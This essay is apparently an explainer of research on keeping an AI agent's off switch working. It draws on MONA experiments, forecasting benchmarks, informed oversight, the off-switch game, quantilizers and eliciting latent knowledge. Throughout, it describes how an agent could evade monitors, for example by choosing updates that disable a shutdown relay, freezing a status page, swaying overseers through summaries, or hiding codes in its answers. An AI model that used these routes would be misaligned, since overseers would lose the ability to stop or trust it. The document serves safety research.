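The loan experiment is the most relevant to shutdown, because the hidden signal was in a summary and changed a later decision. The monitor rarely penalized either agent, so no one could tell from its record which one was cheating. A server agent could learn to describe its own faults in a similarly reassuring tone.

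MONA can work even when the overseers' foresight is imperfect. In the camera setting, Farquhar and colleagues added noise to the approval signal and could still get good behaviour, although the agent had to plan more steps ahead. But in the loan setting, the cheating returned when they based approval on outcomes. They had a frozen copy of the model finish each task and used the result as approval, and the agent learned to sway the copy through its tone. Overseers can therefore use the results of drills to improve their own forecasts, but rewarding the agent for those results would give it a reason to manipulate them.

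A learned approval signal may also be too weak for the agent to learn its task. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced the ideal approval signal in the camera setting with one learned from examples. In the original results, the agent cheated in 91.5 percent of episodes after ordinary training. With MONA, it never cheated and behaved as intended in 99.9 percent of episodes. With the best learned signal, the agent also never cheated, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9 percent of episodes, and an agent that fails this often has few chances to cheat. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million originally, and mostly ran each version once.

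Under MONA, the agent still has an incentive to persuade the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that it can gain by making a human rater believe that an action will turn out well. The agent doesn't need a multi-step plan to gain from the weekly summary, because it only needs the overseers to approve of it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), also from Google DeepMind, says that a highly powerful agent could exploit approval, even though this kind of training leaves much less room for cheating. Paul Christiano uses the term "informed oversight problem" for the task of judging an agent that knows more than its judge.

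Relying on human foresight also limits what the agent can learn. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts later called the move brilliant, but they first thought it was a blunder, so an overseer wouldn't have approved it in advance.

Overseers could foresee more by consulting a research team or a prediction market, but they would have to ask the right question. In the loan setting, traders might spot the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward without ever mentioning the cheating. Overseers of the server agent should therefore ask whether they would still stop the agent after a serious fault, rather than whether the update will succeed.

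### How accurate are human and AI forecasters?

AI systems now forecast public events about as well as the best human forecasters. ForecastBench compares them with superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting such events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports that several systems are statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. One, from the company Cassi AI, ranks above them on prediction-platform questions, which often concern one-off events.

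The forecasting platform Metaculus has found a similar change by having people and AI systems answer the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their lead had been 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still outscored every individual bot.

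The ForecastBench comparison is less direct because the superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and the AI systems have answered different ones since. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, points this out in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. The institute adjusts for the difficulty of the questions but agrees that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), which describes another system that matched the superforecasters, calls ForecastBench relatively easy.

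Estimating an AI's influence over its own shutdown also requires forecasting how likely shutdown is depending on which action the AI takes. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports that AI systems the institute tested about a year earlier did significantly worse on questions of the form "if A happens, how likely is B?" Experts he spoke to thought the systems had probably improved but were still behind the best superforecasters.

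The institute is now testing forecasts of cause and effect in *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens. Engineers can do much the same with a saved copy of a server, which would help with the mechanism question, but they can't rerun events with the same overseers as they were before reading the first summary.

### Rare events at one's own institution

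Forecasters of public events can use news reports, statistics and past cases, whereas a company may have sent only two stop orders. An AI forecaster could study those two cases and the company's drills, and it might notice habits that the overseers don't see in themselves. But its success at forecasting elections and share prices is weak evidence of how well it would do here.

A good average score can also hide large errors about rare events. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 updates a 1 percent chance of disabling the relay when the real chance is 3 percent. There is about a 20 percent chance that at most one update will disable it, so the forecasts may look accurate. ForecastBench uses a version of the Brier score, which is based on the squared difference between the forecast and the result. Forecasting 1 percent instead of 3 percent worsens that score by the same average amount as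 forecasting 52 percent instead of 50 percent, even though it means updates would disable the relay three times as often as forecast.

Small errors matter even more when the overseers subtract one forecast from another. If the forecasts with and without the update can each be off by 0.05, the estimated influence can be off by 0.10, which is twice the guardrail's threshold. Asking one forecaster to estimate the change directly might help, since some of the errors would cancel out.

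Forecasters have also been worse at predicting AI than at predicting most other things. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters were among those who underestimated it most. Alexander cites top forecasters who, in the summer of 2026, gave AI a 5 percent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year. AI solved one in November. Overseers who underestimate an agent's abilities will probably also underestimate how much it can affect their off switch or their judgement.

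Unlike the sources of the questions on ForecastBench and Metaculus, an agent rewarded for approved updates benefits when the forecasters are wrong. The overseers' forecasts of influence could therefore be accurate for ordinary updates and much too low for the ones the agent learns to propose.

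## What breaks when the agent knows more than the estimator?

An estimator can be right about updates in general and wrong about the ones that get installed, because the acting agent may choose them using knowledge that the estimator lacks. This knowledge gap can take three forms:

- **The agent has seen more.** While fixing a network fault, the server agent noticed that stop orders now reach the relay through an old test machine. It proposes to switch the machine off to save power. The estimator has only the official network diagram, which shows nothing important connected to that machine.
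- **The agent can compute more.** The agent and the estimator both have every file on the server. After a restart, each program gets a network port that depends on all the installed software, and a few versions of a photo library would leave the relay without one. The agent spends an hour working through 50 versions, while the estimator has two seconds for each proposal.
- **The agent uses concepts the estimator lacks.** The agent trained on records from millions of servers and learned to recognise a traffic pattern that precedes lost messages. Engineers have no name for the pattern, and none of the estimator's theories refers to it. An update that will produce the pattern just when a stop order is due therefore looks like any other update.

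### Right on average, wrong for the chosen update

Suppose the overseers will send a stop order tonight, and an intact relay delivers it with probability 0.98. Each update the agent could write has an independent 1 percent chance of disabling the relay, and the estimator can't tell which updates would do so. The estimated reduction in the probability of shutdown is therefore 0.01 × 0.98 = 0.0098 for every update. The guardrail's threshold is 0.02, so it allows them all.

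The agent drafts 50 updates and can tell which ones would disable the relay. If it proposes a disabling update whenever it has one, the chance that it does so is

1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 0.395.

The probability of shutdown then falls by 0.395 × 0.98 ≈ 0.387 on average, which is about 40 times the estimate.

An auditor who tried out all the drafts, night after night, would find the estimator perfectly calibrated, since one draft in a hundred disables the relay. But 0.0098 is the right figure for a draft picked at random, and the agent doesn't pick at random. If x stands for everything the estimator can see, it has computed

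E[influence | x],

whereas the overseers need

E[influence | x, and the agent chose this update].

The two are equal if, among updates that look the same to the estimator, the agent's choice has nothing to do with their influence. The more drafts the agent compares, the further apart they can get:

| Drafts compared | Estimated fall in shutdown probability | Actual average fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0098 | 0.0098 |
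| 10 | 0.0098 | 0.094 |
| 50 | 0.0098 | 0.387 |
| 200 | 0.0098 | 0.849 |

The chosen update is one of the drafts, so the fall it causes can't be larger than the combined falls from all the drafts. With 50 drafts, the average fall is therefore at most 50 times the estimate. To account for this, a guardrail could divide its threshold by the number of drafts, which here means approving only updates with an estimate of 0.0004 or less. That would block every update in the example, and it requires someone to know how many options the agent weighed before it wrote one down.

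The estimator could instead learn from the agent's record. If the overseers tested the relay after each installation, they would find that about 40 percent of the installed updates had disabled it. The estimator would then expect a fall of about 0.387 from anything this agent proposed, so the guardrail would block everything. That would protect the relay after the first few failures, but it would also prevent the agent from doing any useful work.

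Tests on a weaker agent may give no warning, because an agent that can't tell which drafts are harmful has only the influence the estimator predicts. *Embedded Agency* (2019) makes a similar point about systems that manipulate the measure people judge them by. Manipulation that comes from the system's own optimisation appears only once that optimisation is powerful enough.

### An agent that only wants less downtime

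This can happen even if the agent doesn't care about shutdown. Suppose its developers score it on how long the website stays up, and the relay's hourly self-test freezes the site for two seconds. An update that disables the relay also ends the freezes. If the drafts are otherwise equally good, an agent that picks the one with the least downtime will pick a disabling update whenever the drafts include one, and the average fall is again 0.387.

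A much weaker link between disabling the relay and a draft's score is enough to exceed the threshold. If the drafts' scores follow a bell curve and disabling the relay raises a draft's score by one standard deviation, the best of 50 drafts disables the relay about 6 percent of the time. This lowers the probability of shutdown by about 0.06 on average, three times the threshold.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) covers the general case, in which a measured score is the sum of the true goal and an error. Selecting for the score keeps helping if extreme values of the goal are more common than extreme errors. As extreme errors become relatively more common, strong selection first stops helping and then lowers the true goal's value.

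With unlimited optimisation, one error in an agent's values can be enough to produce the worst outcome. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, give the example of an agent that controls two switches at a railway junction. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where 0 is a crash. The agent assigns the same values to the three safe settings but assigns 1 to the crash, so it will cause the crash if it optimises hard enough.

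Cross and colleagues prove that this can happen in any finite world where people value some states more than others but regard none as perfect. In such a world, a test that tolerates even one wrongly valued state will pass some agent that produces the worst outcome. They don't show how often training would produce such an agent. If people regard some states as perfect, the test can usually safely tolerate as many errors as there are perfect states. Many updates leave the relay fully intact, so a test of shutdown seems able to tolerate many errors. The agent's task leaves less room for error, because a website can nearly always be a little faster.

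### Blocking a repair

The estimator's ignorance can also make an estimate far too alarming. Suppose the agent learns from a sensor that the disk holding the relay's settings has a 60 percent chance of failing before tonight's stop order. It proposes to copy the settings to a sound disk and point the relay there. If nobody acts, the order works with probability 0.4 × 0.98 = 0.392. After the repair, it works with probability 0.97, so the agent's true influence is +0.578.

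The estimator doesn't receive the sensor's readings. It detects an update that rewrites the relay's settings, and three in ten such updates in its records broke the relay. It therefore estimates an influence of −0.294, and the guardrail blocks the repair as likely tampering. The off switch will probably fail, but the overseers still believe it works 98 times in 100.

Such errors can do lasting damage. If the developers reward the agent only for approved updates, it learns that work on the relay is never rewarded and stops proposing repairs. The overseers then lose the benefit of the agent's extra knowledge when they need it most.

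### When a cautious bound helps

The shortlist guardrail of Bengio and colleagues uses the most alarming plausible theory. Its guarantee covers every proposal at once, so an agent shouldn't be able to beat it by choosing among proposals. Whether that holds here depends on where the 1 percent comes from.

It could be the posterior probability of a theory under which the update is certain to disable the relay, as in the trial-run example. If α is small enough, the guardrail then blocks all 50 drafts, so the agent's skill at choosing among them is useless.

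But the 1 percent could also be chance within every theory. Suppose that under every theory, including the true one, one update in a hundred happens to leave the relay without a port, and the estimator can't tell which from what it sees. Each theory then predicts a fall of 0.0098, so the largest predicted fall is also 0.0098 and the update passes. This doesn't contradict the proposition, which bounds the risk *given the context the estimator has*. That context doesn't include the fact that the agent selected the update, and the true risk given that context is 0.0098.

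To restore the protection, the context must include the fact that this agent chose the update, and some theory on the shortlist must describe an agent that can spot port conflicts and gains from them. That theory predicts a fall of 0.387, which is enough for a block. The estimator doesn't have to know the trick, but it does have to take seriously that the agent may know one. This can help even when the agent uses concepts that nobody else has. The drawback is the over-caution described earlier, since the same theory leads to blocks on almost everything the agent proposes. If no plausible theory covers either the trick or an agent that knows one, the bound gives no protection.

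### The informed oversight problem

In 2016, Christiano posed the informed oversight problem of how to reward an agent that knows more about its action than its overseer does. In one of his examples, the overseer wants original art, and the AI can copy an obscure picture with small changes. The AI knows which picture it copied, but the overseer would have to search through everything ever painted to find the original, so even an overseer far more intelligent than the AI might reward the plagiarism.

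Arbital's *Informed oversight* states this formally. An agent A produces an action y, and a more capable overseer B gives it a reward B(y). B wants A to do its best to maximise B's utility, U(y). The reward achieves this if B(y) is an efficient estimate of U(y) relative to A, which means that A can't predict whether the estimate is too high or too low. From A's point of view, maximising the reward is then the same as maximising U. *Informed oversight* adds that B's estimate is rarely this good, even when B is smarter than A.

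Efficiency in this sense is stricter than calibration. The estimate of 0.0098 is calibrated over the 50 drafts, but the agent can predict that it is much too low for the disabling ones and a little too high for the others. If the expected error were zero for each draft given everything the agent knows, it would also be zero for whichever draft the agent picked, so the agent could not exploit the estimate by choosing among drafts.

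Christiano's security example is closer to shutdown. Someone wants an AI to protect their computers and rewards it whenever no attack seems to have happened. The AI can stop the attacks, or it can disable whatever would have revealed them. The owner may be able to read every bit that crosses the network without understanding the bits well enough to tell which the AI did.

### An off-switch game with private information

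The original off-switch game assumes the human knows everything the AI knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, AAAI 2025) drops that assumption. The human and the AI each make a private observation. The AI can then act, switch itself off, or wait for the human, who either allows the action or switches the AI off. Both receive the same payoff, so the AI has no reason to cheat the human.

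In their main example, a human wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows whether the code it has written is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code gives these payoffs, and not running it gives 0:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

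If the AI always waits, the human has to decide without knowing which code she has. On version 1.0, running it is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0, it is worth +2 on average, so she agrees. The average payoff is then 1. It rises to 7/4 if the AI runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, because she can then infer from the waiting that the code is modern. So even an AI that shares a rational human's goal can do best by sometimes bypassing her off switch. Always waiting also leads to over-blocking, since the human on version 1.0 turns down legacy code that would have been worth 3 because, for all she knows, it will crash her computer.

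Garber and colleagues then find that the pair can reach the best payoff with the AI always waiting if the AI's observation adds nothing to what the human knows. If the human's observation adds nothing to what the AI knows, they can reach it with the AI never waiting. By the second result, the server agent could ignore the off switch if it knew everything its overseers know. But that result assumes that the AI and the human share a payoff, and the overseers want an off switch in case the agent's goals differ from theirs.

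Most real cases lie between these extremes, and there the results are less intuitive. Giving either side more information never lowers the best payoff the two can reach. It can, however, make the AI wait less. Garber and colleagues show this with a variant that has three equally likely versions and two types of code:

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
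| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

When the human sees only the first digit of the version number, the best plan is for the AI to always wait, for a payoff of 1. When she sees the whole number, the best plan is for the AI to run type A at once and wait only with type B, for a payoff of 4/3. Giving the human better information therefore halves how often the AI defers to her. If its developers required the AI to wait every time, the payoff would be 7/6, so keeping the off switch lowers the payoff by only 1/6 here.

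The AI can also wait less often when it knows less, when it can send the human more messages, or when the human can send it fewer. A longer version of *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) describes games in which one extra message takes the AI from always waiting to almost never waiting. If the AI can communicate its whole observation, always waiting is optimal again.

Garber and colleagues also consider a human who infers nothing from the AI's decision to wait. Extra information can make her decisions worse, so an AI that maximizes payoff may have an incentive to keep her less informed. This is uncomfortable for overseers who rely on an agent's logs, because it can happen even when the agent's goals don't conflict with theirs.

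These results all prove that such cases can occur, but Garber and colleagues leave open how often they arise outside constructed examples. The game also lasts a single round and assumes that asking the human carries no penalty.

### Closing the gap

Giving the estimator everything the agent observes would have saved the old test machine and allowed the disk repair. But it wouldn't help an estimator that lacks the time or the concepts to use those observations. Much of what the agent knows also comes from training on records from millions of servers, so the estimator would need those records too, and would have to learn as much from them as the agent did.

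Closing most of the gap may not be enough. Suppose the shared data let the estimator recognise 90 percent of the disabling updates. One draft in a thousand is then harmful and undetected, and the agent has at least one such draft among its 50 about 4.9 percent of the time. If it always proposes that draft, the probability of shutdown falls by about 0.048 on average. That fall is an eighth of its earlier size but still more than twice the threshold.

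A more capable estimator could close the gap in computing. It also has an advantage because it needs to examine only the update the agent proposes. If the agent took an hour to work through 50 versions of the photo library, an equally fast estimator could check one in 72 seconds. But checking isn't always easier. In the art example, finding the original picture may take years, even though copying it takes only a few minutes.

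The estimator has to know the particular facts that the agent uses, so being generally superior to the agent isn't enough either. *Towards formalizing universality*, a forum post, calls the required property "ascription universality." A question-answering system has it if it is better informed than any particular simpler computation. An estimator with this property relative to the agent would know about the disabled relay whenever the agent did. The post asks whether large enough teams of people could have it, or whether some kinds of reasoning work but remain beyond human understanding.

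Cost is another obstacle to using a more capable estimator. Developers can train an agent with an overseer that costs ten times as much to run as the agent if the overseer scores well under a tenth of the agent's actions. A guardrail has to check every action, so developers can't reduce its cost this way. And if the more capable estimator is itself a general-purpose AI, developers again have to ask whether they can trust it. They might instead try to extract the knowledge from the agent, which is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

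### Refusing what the estimator can't judge

The overseers could allow only actions that the estimator understands. This may be quite workable for an agent that just edits web pages, but it gives up some of the benefit of having a more capable agent. For example, a more capable agent may have learned from its training data that restarting the servers in a certain order prevents crashes, although nobody can explain why. The overseers must then either allow the restarts because they have worked before, without understanding their other effects, or tolerate the crashes until someone can explain why the order matters.

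The overseers may also understand only part of an update, knowing exactly what it does to the website but not that it affects the ports. Asking the agent for its reasons helps an honest agent make its case, but an agent looking for updates that disable the relay and also have an ordinary explanation will find some. The overseers would also need someone to point out what is *wrong* with an update, and the agent proposing it has no reason to do that.

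The estimator could also abstain when it is unsure. This works when its uncertainty is detectable, for example because an update resembles nothing in its records. But the relay estimator's records contain thousands of similar updates, and its 1 percent estimate is well supported, so it would not abstain. The danger comes from what the agent knows, which the estimator can't detect by checking for gaps in its own data.

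Someone also has to decide what happens after the estimator abstains. If the rule is to do nothing, the relay's failing disk stays in use. If a human decides, she may know no more than the estimator did, like the user who refuses harmless legacy code.

### Limiting selection

The estimate of 0.0098 fails because the agent searches the drafts for the worst one. The overseers could therefore limit the search instead of trying to match the agent's knowledge. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), summarises a way to do this proposed by MIRI's Jessica Taylor. Her quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a human would be likely to take. It ranks them by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q, which is the top tenth when q = 0.1.

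The guarantee follows from one observation. Restricting the choice to the top tenth makes an action at most ten times as likely as it was in the base distribution. For any cost that is never negative, it follows that

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of the base distribution.

In the relay example, the base cost is 0.0098, so a quantilizer with q = 0.1 lowers the probability of shutdown by at most 0.098 on average. It reaches that limit if every disabling update ranks in the top tenth, because one in ten of the updates it chooses from then disables the relay. An agent that picks the worst of 50 drafts lowers the probability by about four times as much. Taylor also proves that no other strategy with the same limit on costs achieves a higher expected utility.

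The bound holds whatever the agent knows. Nobody has to identify the harmful updates or count the options the agent considered. *Embedded Agency* describes quantilizing as a way to specify safe classes of actions "without trusting every individual action in the class".

This bound is weak, however, because a fall of 0.098 is still almost five times the threshold. Keeping the fall within 0.02 would require a q of at least 0.49, which means the agent would pick at random from roughly the better half of the drafts. Its updates would then be only a little better than an average engineer's.

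Quantilization also depends on the base distribution. If the agent writes the drafts, it can fill all 50 places with updates that disable the relay, and choosing at random among them gives no protection. The drafts should come from another source, perhaps a model trained to imitate the company's engineers, with the agent only ranking them. *when to use quantilization*, another forum post, argues for trusting such a source because people who write down a goal may forget to mention some possible failures, but can be expected to mention the mistakes they often make themselves. MIRI warns that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

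Repeated decisions are a more serious problem. Suppose no single update is harmful, but one sequence of six disables the relay, and engineers would produce that sequence by chance once in ten million tries. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 can make each step ten times as likely, so it can make the whole sequence a million times as likely, which raises its probability to one in ten. Choosing all six updates as a single plan from the top tenth of plans would make the sequence at most ten times as likely. But someone would then have to generate and rank whole plans, and the agent couldn't respond to what happened between updates.

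Limited selection works better when the estimator is better informed. Suppose shared observations let the estimator catch 90 percent of the disabling updates, and a quantilizer with q = 0.1 chooses among the drafts that pass. About one in a thousand of those drafts is harmful, so the average fall in the probability of shutdown is at most about 0.01, half the threshold. Neither measure alone keeps the fall that low. The calculation assumes that the engineers' drafts aren't adversarial and that the overseers apply it to one update at a time.

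## Can the agent's own knowledge be drawn out?

The server agent that proposed switching off the old test machine already had the fact the estimator lacked: stop orders pass through that machine. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training a model to report what it knows in cases like this, where people can't check the answer. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), sets out the problem. It counts a model as knowing something if the model relies on the information to do its task well, even if it never puts the information into words.

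### The vault and its camera

Their example is the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. The owner can watch the diamond through a camera but can't operate the machinery, so an AI system does it in three steps:

1. A **predictor** takes the current camera footage and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the footage that would follow.
2. People judge samples of predicted footage, and another model learns to predict their judgements.
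3. A search program tries many sequences of actions and carries out the one whose footage should look best to people.

The search may choose a plan that lets a thief take the diamond and leaves a picture of it in front of the camera, since the footage would look perfect. But to predict that footage, the predictor's calculations have to account for the picture. If people could get an honest answer from the predictor about whether the diamond was still in the room, they could reject the plan without understanding how the trick worked.

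Christiano and colleagues don't want to depend on the owner installing more cameras, because a capable enough system might find plans that fool every camera, and the owner would be in an endless race against their own security system.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" suggests adding a **reporter**, an extra output that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions in ordinary language. People would train it on simple cases where they are sure of the answer and hope it stays honest in cases they can't judge.

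### Two reporters with the same training answers

At least two kinds of reporter would do perfectly in this training:

- The **direct translator** finds what the predictor has worked out about the diamond and puts it into human terms. If the predictor stores what is at each point in space, the translator looks up where the diamond is and answers "in the vault" or "in the thief's bag".
- The **human simulator** looks only at the footage and the actions, and works out what a person who saw them would believe.

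In the training cases, people's beliefs are correct, so the two reporters give the same answers. They disagree only when a plan would fool people, which happens only after training.

Mistakes in the training answers make training more likely to favour the human simulator, because it copies them and the direct translator doesn't. Suppose people mislabel 2 of 1,000 cases, and training treats each label as 99 percent reliable. Each mistake then multiplies the odds in favour of the human simulator by 99, so two multiply them by nearly 10,000.

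### Would the stop order still work?

For shutdown, the overseers would ask, "Would the stop order still work after this update?" Suppose the agent proposes an update that overwrites the relay and also makes the overseers' status page keep showing its last healthy reading. A model must account for the frozen reading to predict the page correctly. A direct translator attached to that model answers that the order would fail, which gives the update an influence of −0.98. A human simulator answers that the order would work as well as before, so the influence comes out as zero and the guardrail allows the update.

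The question is a good candidate for elicitation because it has a clear answer. Christiano and colleagues limit themselves to such "narrow" questions, where anyone who understood the situation would agree on the answer. The overseers don't have to learn any new concepts from the model. If a traffic pattern that engineers have no name for would block the shutdown order, the reporter only has to report that the order would fail.

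Narrow questions don't cover subtle persuasion. Christiano and colleagues imagine a very skillfully chosen ten-second advertisement that leads someone to devote their life to paperclips five years later. The viewer could look back over those years and find nothing wrong. Christiano and colleagues tentatively suggest comparing many advertisements that the viewer would have considered equally acceptable. If nearly all the others leave the viewer uninterested in paperclips, the one that doesn't is suspect.

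The overseers could treat the server agent's weekly summaries the same way. Suppose the agent chose one of 50 equally acceptable summaries. If the overseers would still stop a faulty agent after reading any of the other 49, but not after reading the chosen one, that summary is suspect. This check requires honest forecasts of how the overseers would react to summaries they never read, and Christiano and colleagues say it may be an open problem even if narrow elicitation is solved.

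### Theories that people can read

Christiano and colleagues look for a plausible case in which each remedy fails, and they reject the remedy if they find one. They want a method that still works however capable AI becomes, so their counterexamples show how a remedy could fail but don't measure how often it would.

One approach is to improve the training cases. An engineer could write an update that breaks the relay on a copy of the server and fakes the status page. Colleagues who saw only the page would be fooled, but the engineer could supply the right answer. A reporter that predicted what the colleagues believed would then score lower.

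However, suppose engineers could think of 100 weaknesses in the relay, and the author of the update used the ninth. A reporter could imitate an ideal engineer who checks all 100. The reporter would get every training case right and still miss an attack that used a weakness no engineer had thought of.

AI assistants could help engineers find more weaknesses, but the reporter could then imitate the better-informed engineers. Ordinary training may also find useful patterns with far fewer resources than it would take to explain them. Christiano and colleagues compare a future version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that could also explain why a protein folds as it does. The second model might cost much more to train.

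*Imitative generalization* is meant to give people the benefit of that more efficient method. A program searches through possible changes to people's theory of the world and keeps the one that lets them, with AI help, make the best predictions. People then use the improved theory to answer the questions themselves. For the server, this might produce a readable theory of network traffic that engineers could use to check whether a stop order would arrive.

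The counterexample is that the theory that predicts best may not contain the concepts people want to ask about. It might predict every message on the network from thousands of statistical quantities, none of which corresponds to "the relay" or "a stop order". Christiano and colleagues call this *ontology mismatch*. They compare it to aliens simulating our universe and giving us the code. We could run the code and watch ourselves walk around, but would still have to find out which parts of it represented people.

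Christiano and colleagues think the right match might be obvious once someone found it, perhaps after a few years of work. But they couldn't specify a test for recognising it that would work for every theory people might receive. Without such a test, people still need a reporter to translate the theory, and training that reporter might again produce a human simulator.

### Rewarding varied answers

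In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for solutions to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* sorts most of them into families and gives a counterexample to each family. ARC awarded $274,000 in total, and the main prizes went to proposals that survived all the counterexamples it had already published.

Some contestants noticed that a human simulator gives the same answer whenever the footage is the same, while a direct translator would answer differently for a room with the diamond and a room with a picture of it. They therefore proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, or respond more to changes in the predictor's internal state.

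The counterexample is a reporter that uses the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers. It works out which situations a person would consider possible, then picks one at random, weighted by how likely the person would think each one is.

Suppose 1,000 updates all leave the status page looking healthy, but 30 of them break the relay. An engineer who saw the page would put the chance of a broken relay at 3 percent. A direct translator answers "broken" for those 30 updates. The randomising reporter also answers "broken" about 30 times, but only about one of those answers is right. Its answers vary just as much as the direct translator's, so both reporters earn the same reward.

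Other contestants tried to reward only useful variation. They proposed having a second AI use the reporter's answers for some task, such as reconstructing the predictor's internal state, and rewarding the reporter more if the answers help. Random answers would be hard to use, but the reporter could encode hidden information for the second AI in its choice of words, or in its answers to questions that people can't check.

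The designers could block the simplest codes by allowing only yes-or-no answers and requiring the answers to be consistent with each other. ARC replies that some answers could still carry a code, such as answers about what is happening on the dark side of the moon. Designers could drop questions that are obviously irrelevant, but the overseers need to know the state of the relay, and people can't check it when the status page looks healthy either way. A reporter might therefore use its answer about the relay as part of its code. This counterexample assumes that such a code would be easy to compute, and ARC gave prizes to proposals that could be defeated only with that assumption.

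### Asking many reporters

Given a powerful AI and little time to prepare, Christiano and colleagues would train an ensemble of reporters with different data and methods, and treat an action as dangerous if any of them reported tampering. They reason that a reporter that does well in training and then fails has most likely failed by saying what a person would have said. An alarm that no person would have raised therefore deserves attention, even if only one reporter raises it.

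This works only if at least one reporter in the ensemble translates honestly. If each of 20 reporters independently has a 10 percent chance of being a direct translator, the chance of getting at least one is 88 percent. But if the same feature of training pushes all 20 towards the human simulator, they will all approve the frozen status page, and adding more reporters won't help.

Some contestants wanted to keep the reporters that agree with the rest of the ensemble. That could remove the only honest reporter, and the Alignment Research Center notes that if training favours human simulators, a test of agreement will favour them too.

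The rule also fails if the designers train any of the reporters to raise alarms or to give different answers for the sake of it, as rewarding an ensemble for varied answers would do. If 20 randomising reporters each independently call a healthy relay broken 3 percent of the time, 46 percent of harmless updates will draw at least one objection.

### When the wrong reporter is easier to learn

For a small predictor, a direct translator seems likely to be simpler and faster than a human simulator, though ARC's counterexamples often assume the reverse. The simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, while the translator only has to find a few concepts in the predictor. A penalty for complexity would then favour the translator, which answers honestly.

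Christiano and colleagues show how this advantage could disappear, using the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules. They imagine people in that world who see only how many cells are on in each large block of the grid and infer from these counts which objects are there. The predictor tracks individual cells. The translator has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each kind of object, while the human simulator needs only the rules for how objects behave. As the objects get larger, the patterns grow faster than the rules, and eventually the translator becomes more complex than the human simulator. An experiment that produced honest reporters for small models could therefore give false reassurance about larger ones.

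Penalizing slow reporters seems more promising, because a translator can reuse work the predictor has already done. But a reporter can sometimes work out what people will believe sooner than it can work out what is true. For example, once an update freezes the status page, a reporter can tell that the engineers will consider the relay healthy, but it may take much longer to work out whether the relay survives. Under pressure to answer quickly, the reporter could just report what the engineers will believe.

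Overseers could also look for suspicious patterns across several answers. Suppose two updates both overwrite the relay, but only one freezes the status page. A reporter that says "broken" only for the update whose damage is visible is probably a human simulator. But a reporter could learn which checks people can run and keep its answers consistent enough to pass them. Christiano and colleagues concede that this counterexample is far from conclusive, and that some check might make honesty the easiest strategy. In 2021, Christiano estimated a chance of perhaps 50 percent that ELK has a solution that works in the worst case.

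### What feedback on answers can't guarantee

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turn the problem into mathematics. They use causal diagrams that show what the model can observe, what the people who evaluate its answers can observe, and what determines its reward. Let Y be the fact in question, such as whether the stop order would work. An answer is *truthful* if it matches the actual value of Y. It is *honest* if it gives the value that the model itself considers most probable. So the answer y is honest if

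P_model(Y = y | o) ≥ P_model(Y = y′ | o) for every other value y′,

where o is what the model observes and P_model stands for the model's own probabilities.

A model can be honest but wrong if it knows too little. Friedl and colleagues prove that, in suitable environments, a capable enough model with enough information is honest exactly when it is truthful. Under these conditions, rewarding true answers also rewards honest ones, at least in the situations that training covers.

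Outside those situations, the reward depends on an evaluator who can make mistakes. Friedl and colleagues call a model that gives whatever answer the evaluator would believe an *evaluation simulator*, which is their general version of the human simulator. They prove two results about it for "robustly capable" models, which earn the highest possible reward in every situation considered:

- If the evaluator makes mistakes during training and the model can learn to predict them, every robustly capable model is an evaluation simulator.
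- If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an evaluation simulator, as long as the training method has no preference among robustly capable models.

The second result holds because the honest model and the evaluation simulator earn the same reward in every training situation. Suppose the evaluator judges the relay by its status page, and the page is always right during training. A model that reports the relay's real condition and one that reports what the page suggests will both score perfectly. Training that relies only on scores cannot distinguish them, so it may produce either.

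The theorem shows that more training of the same kind can't guarantee honesty, even with perfect labels. This is weaker than the paper's title suggests. A method that favors neither of the two models can, unsurprisingly, produce the wrong one, and the theorem doesn't establish how likely that is. It also doesn't rule out methods that do favor one, such as those that penalize slow reporters or examine the model's internal calculations. Friedl and colleagues assume in their proof that the model and the evaluator share the same concepts, so ontology mismatch would make honesty even harder to guarantee.

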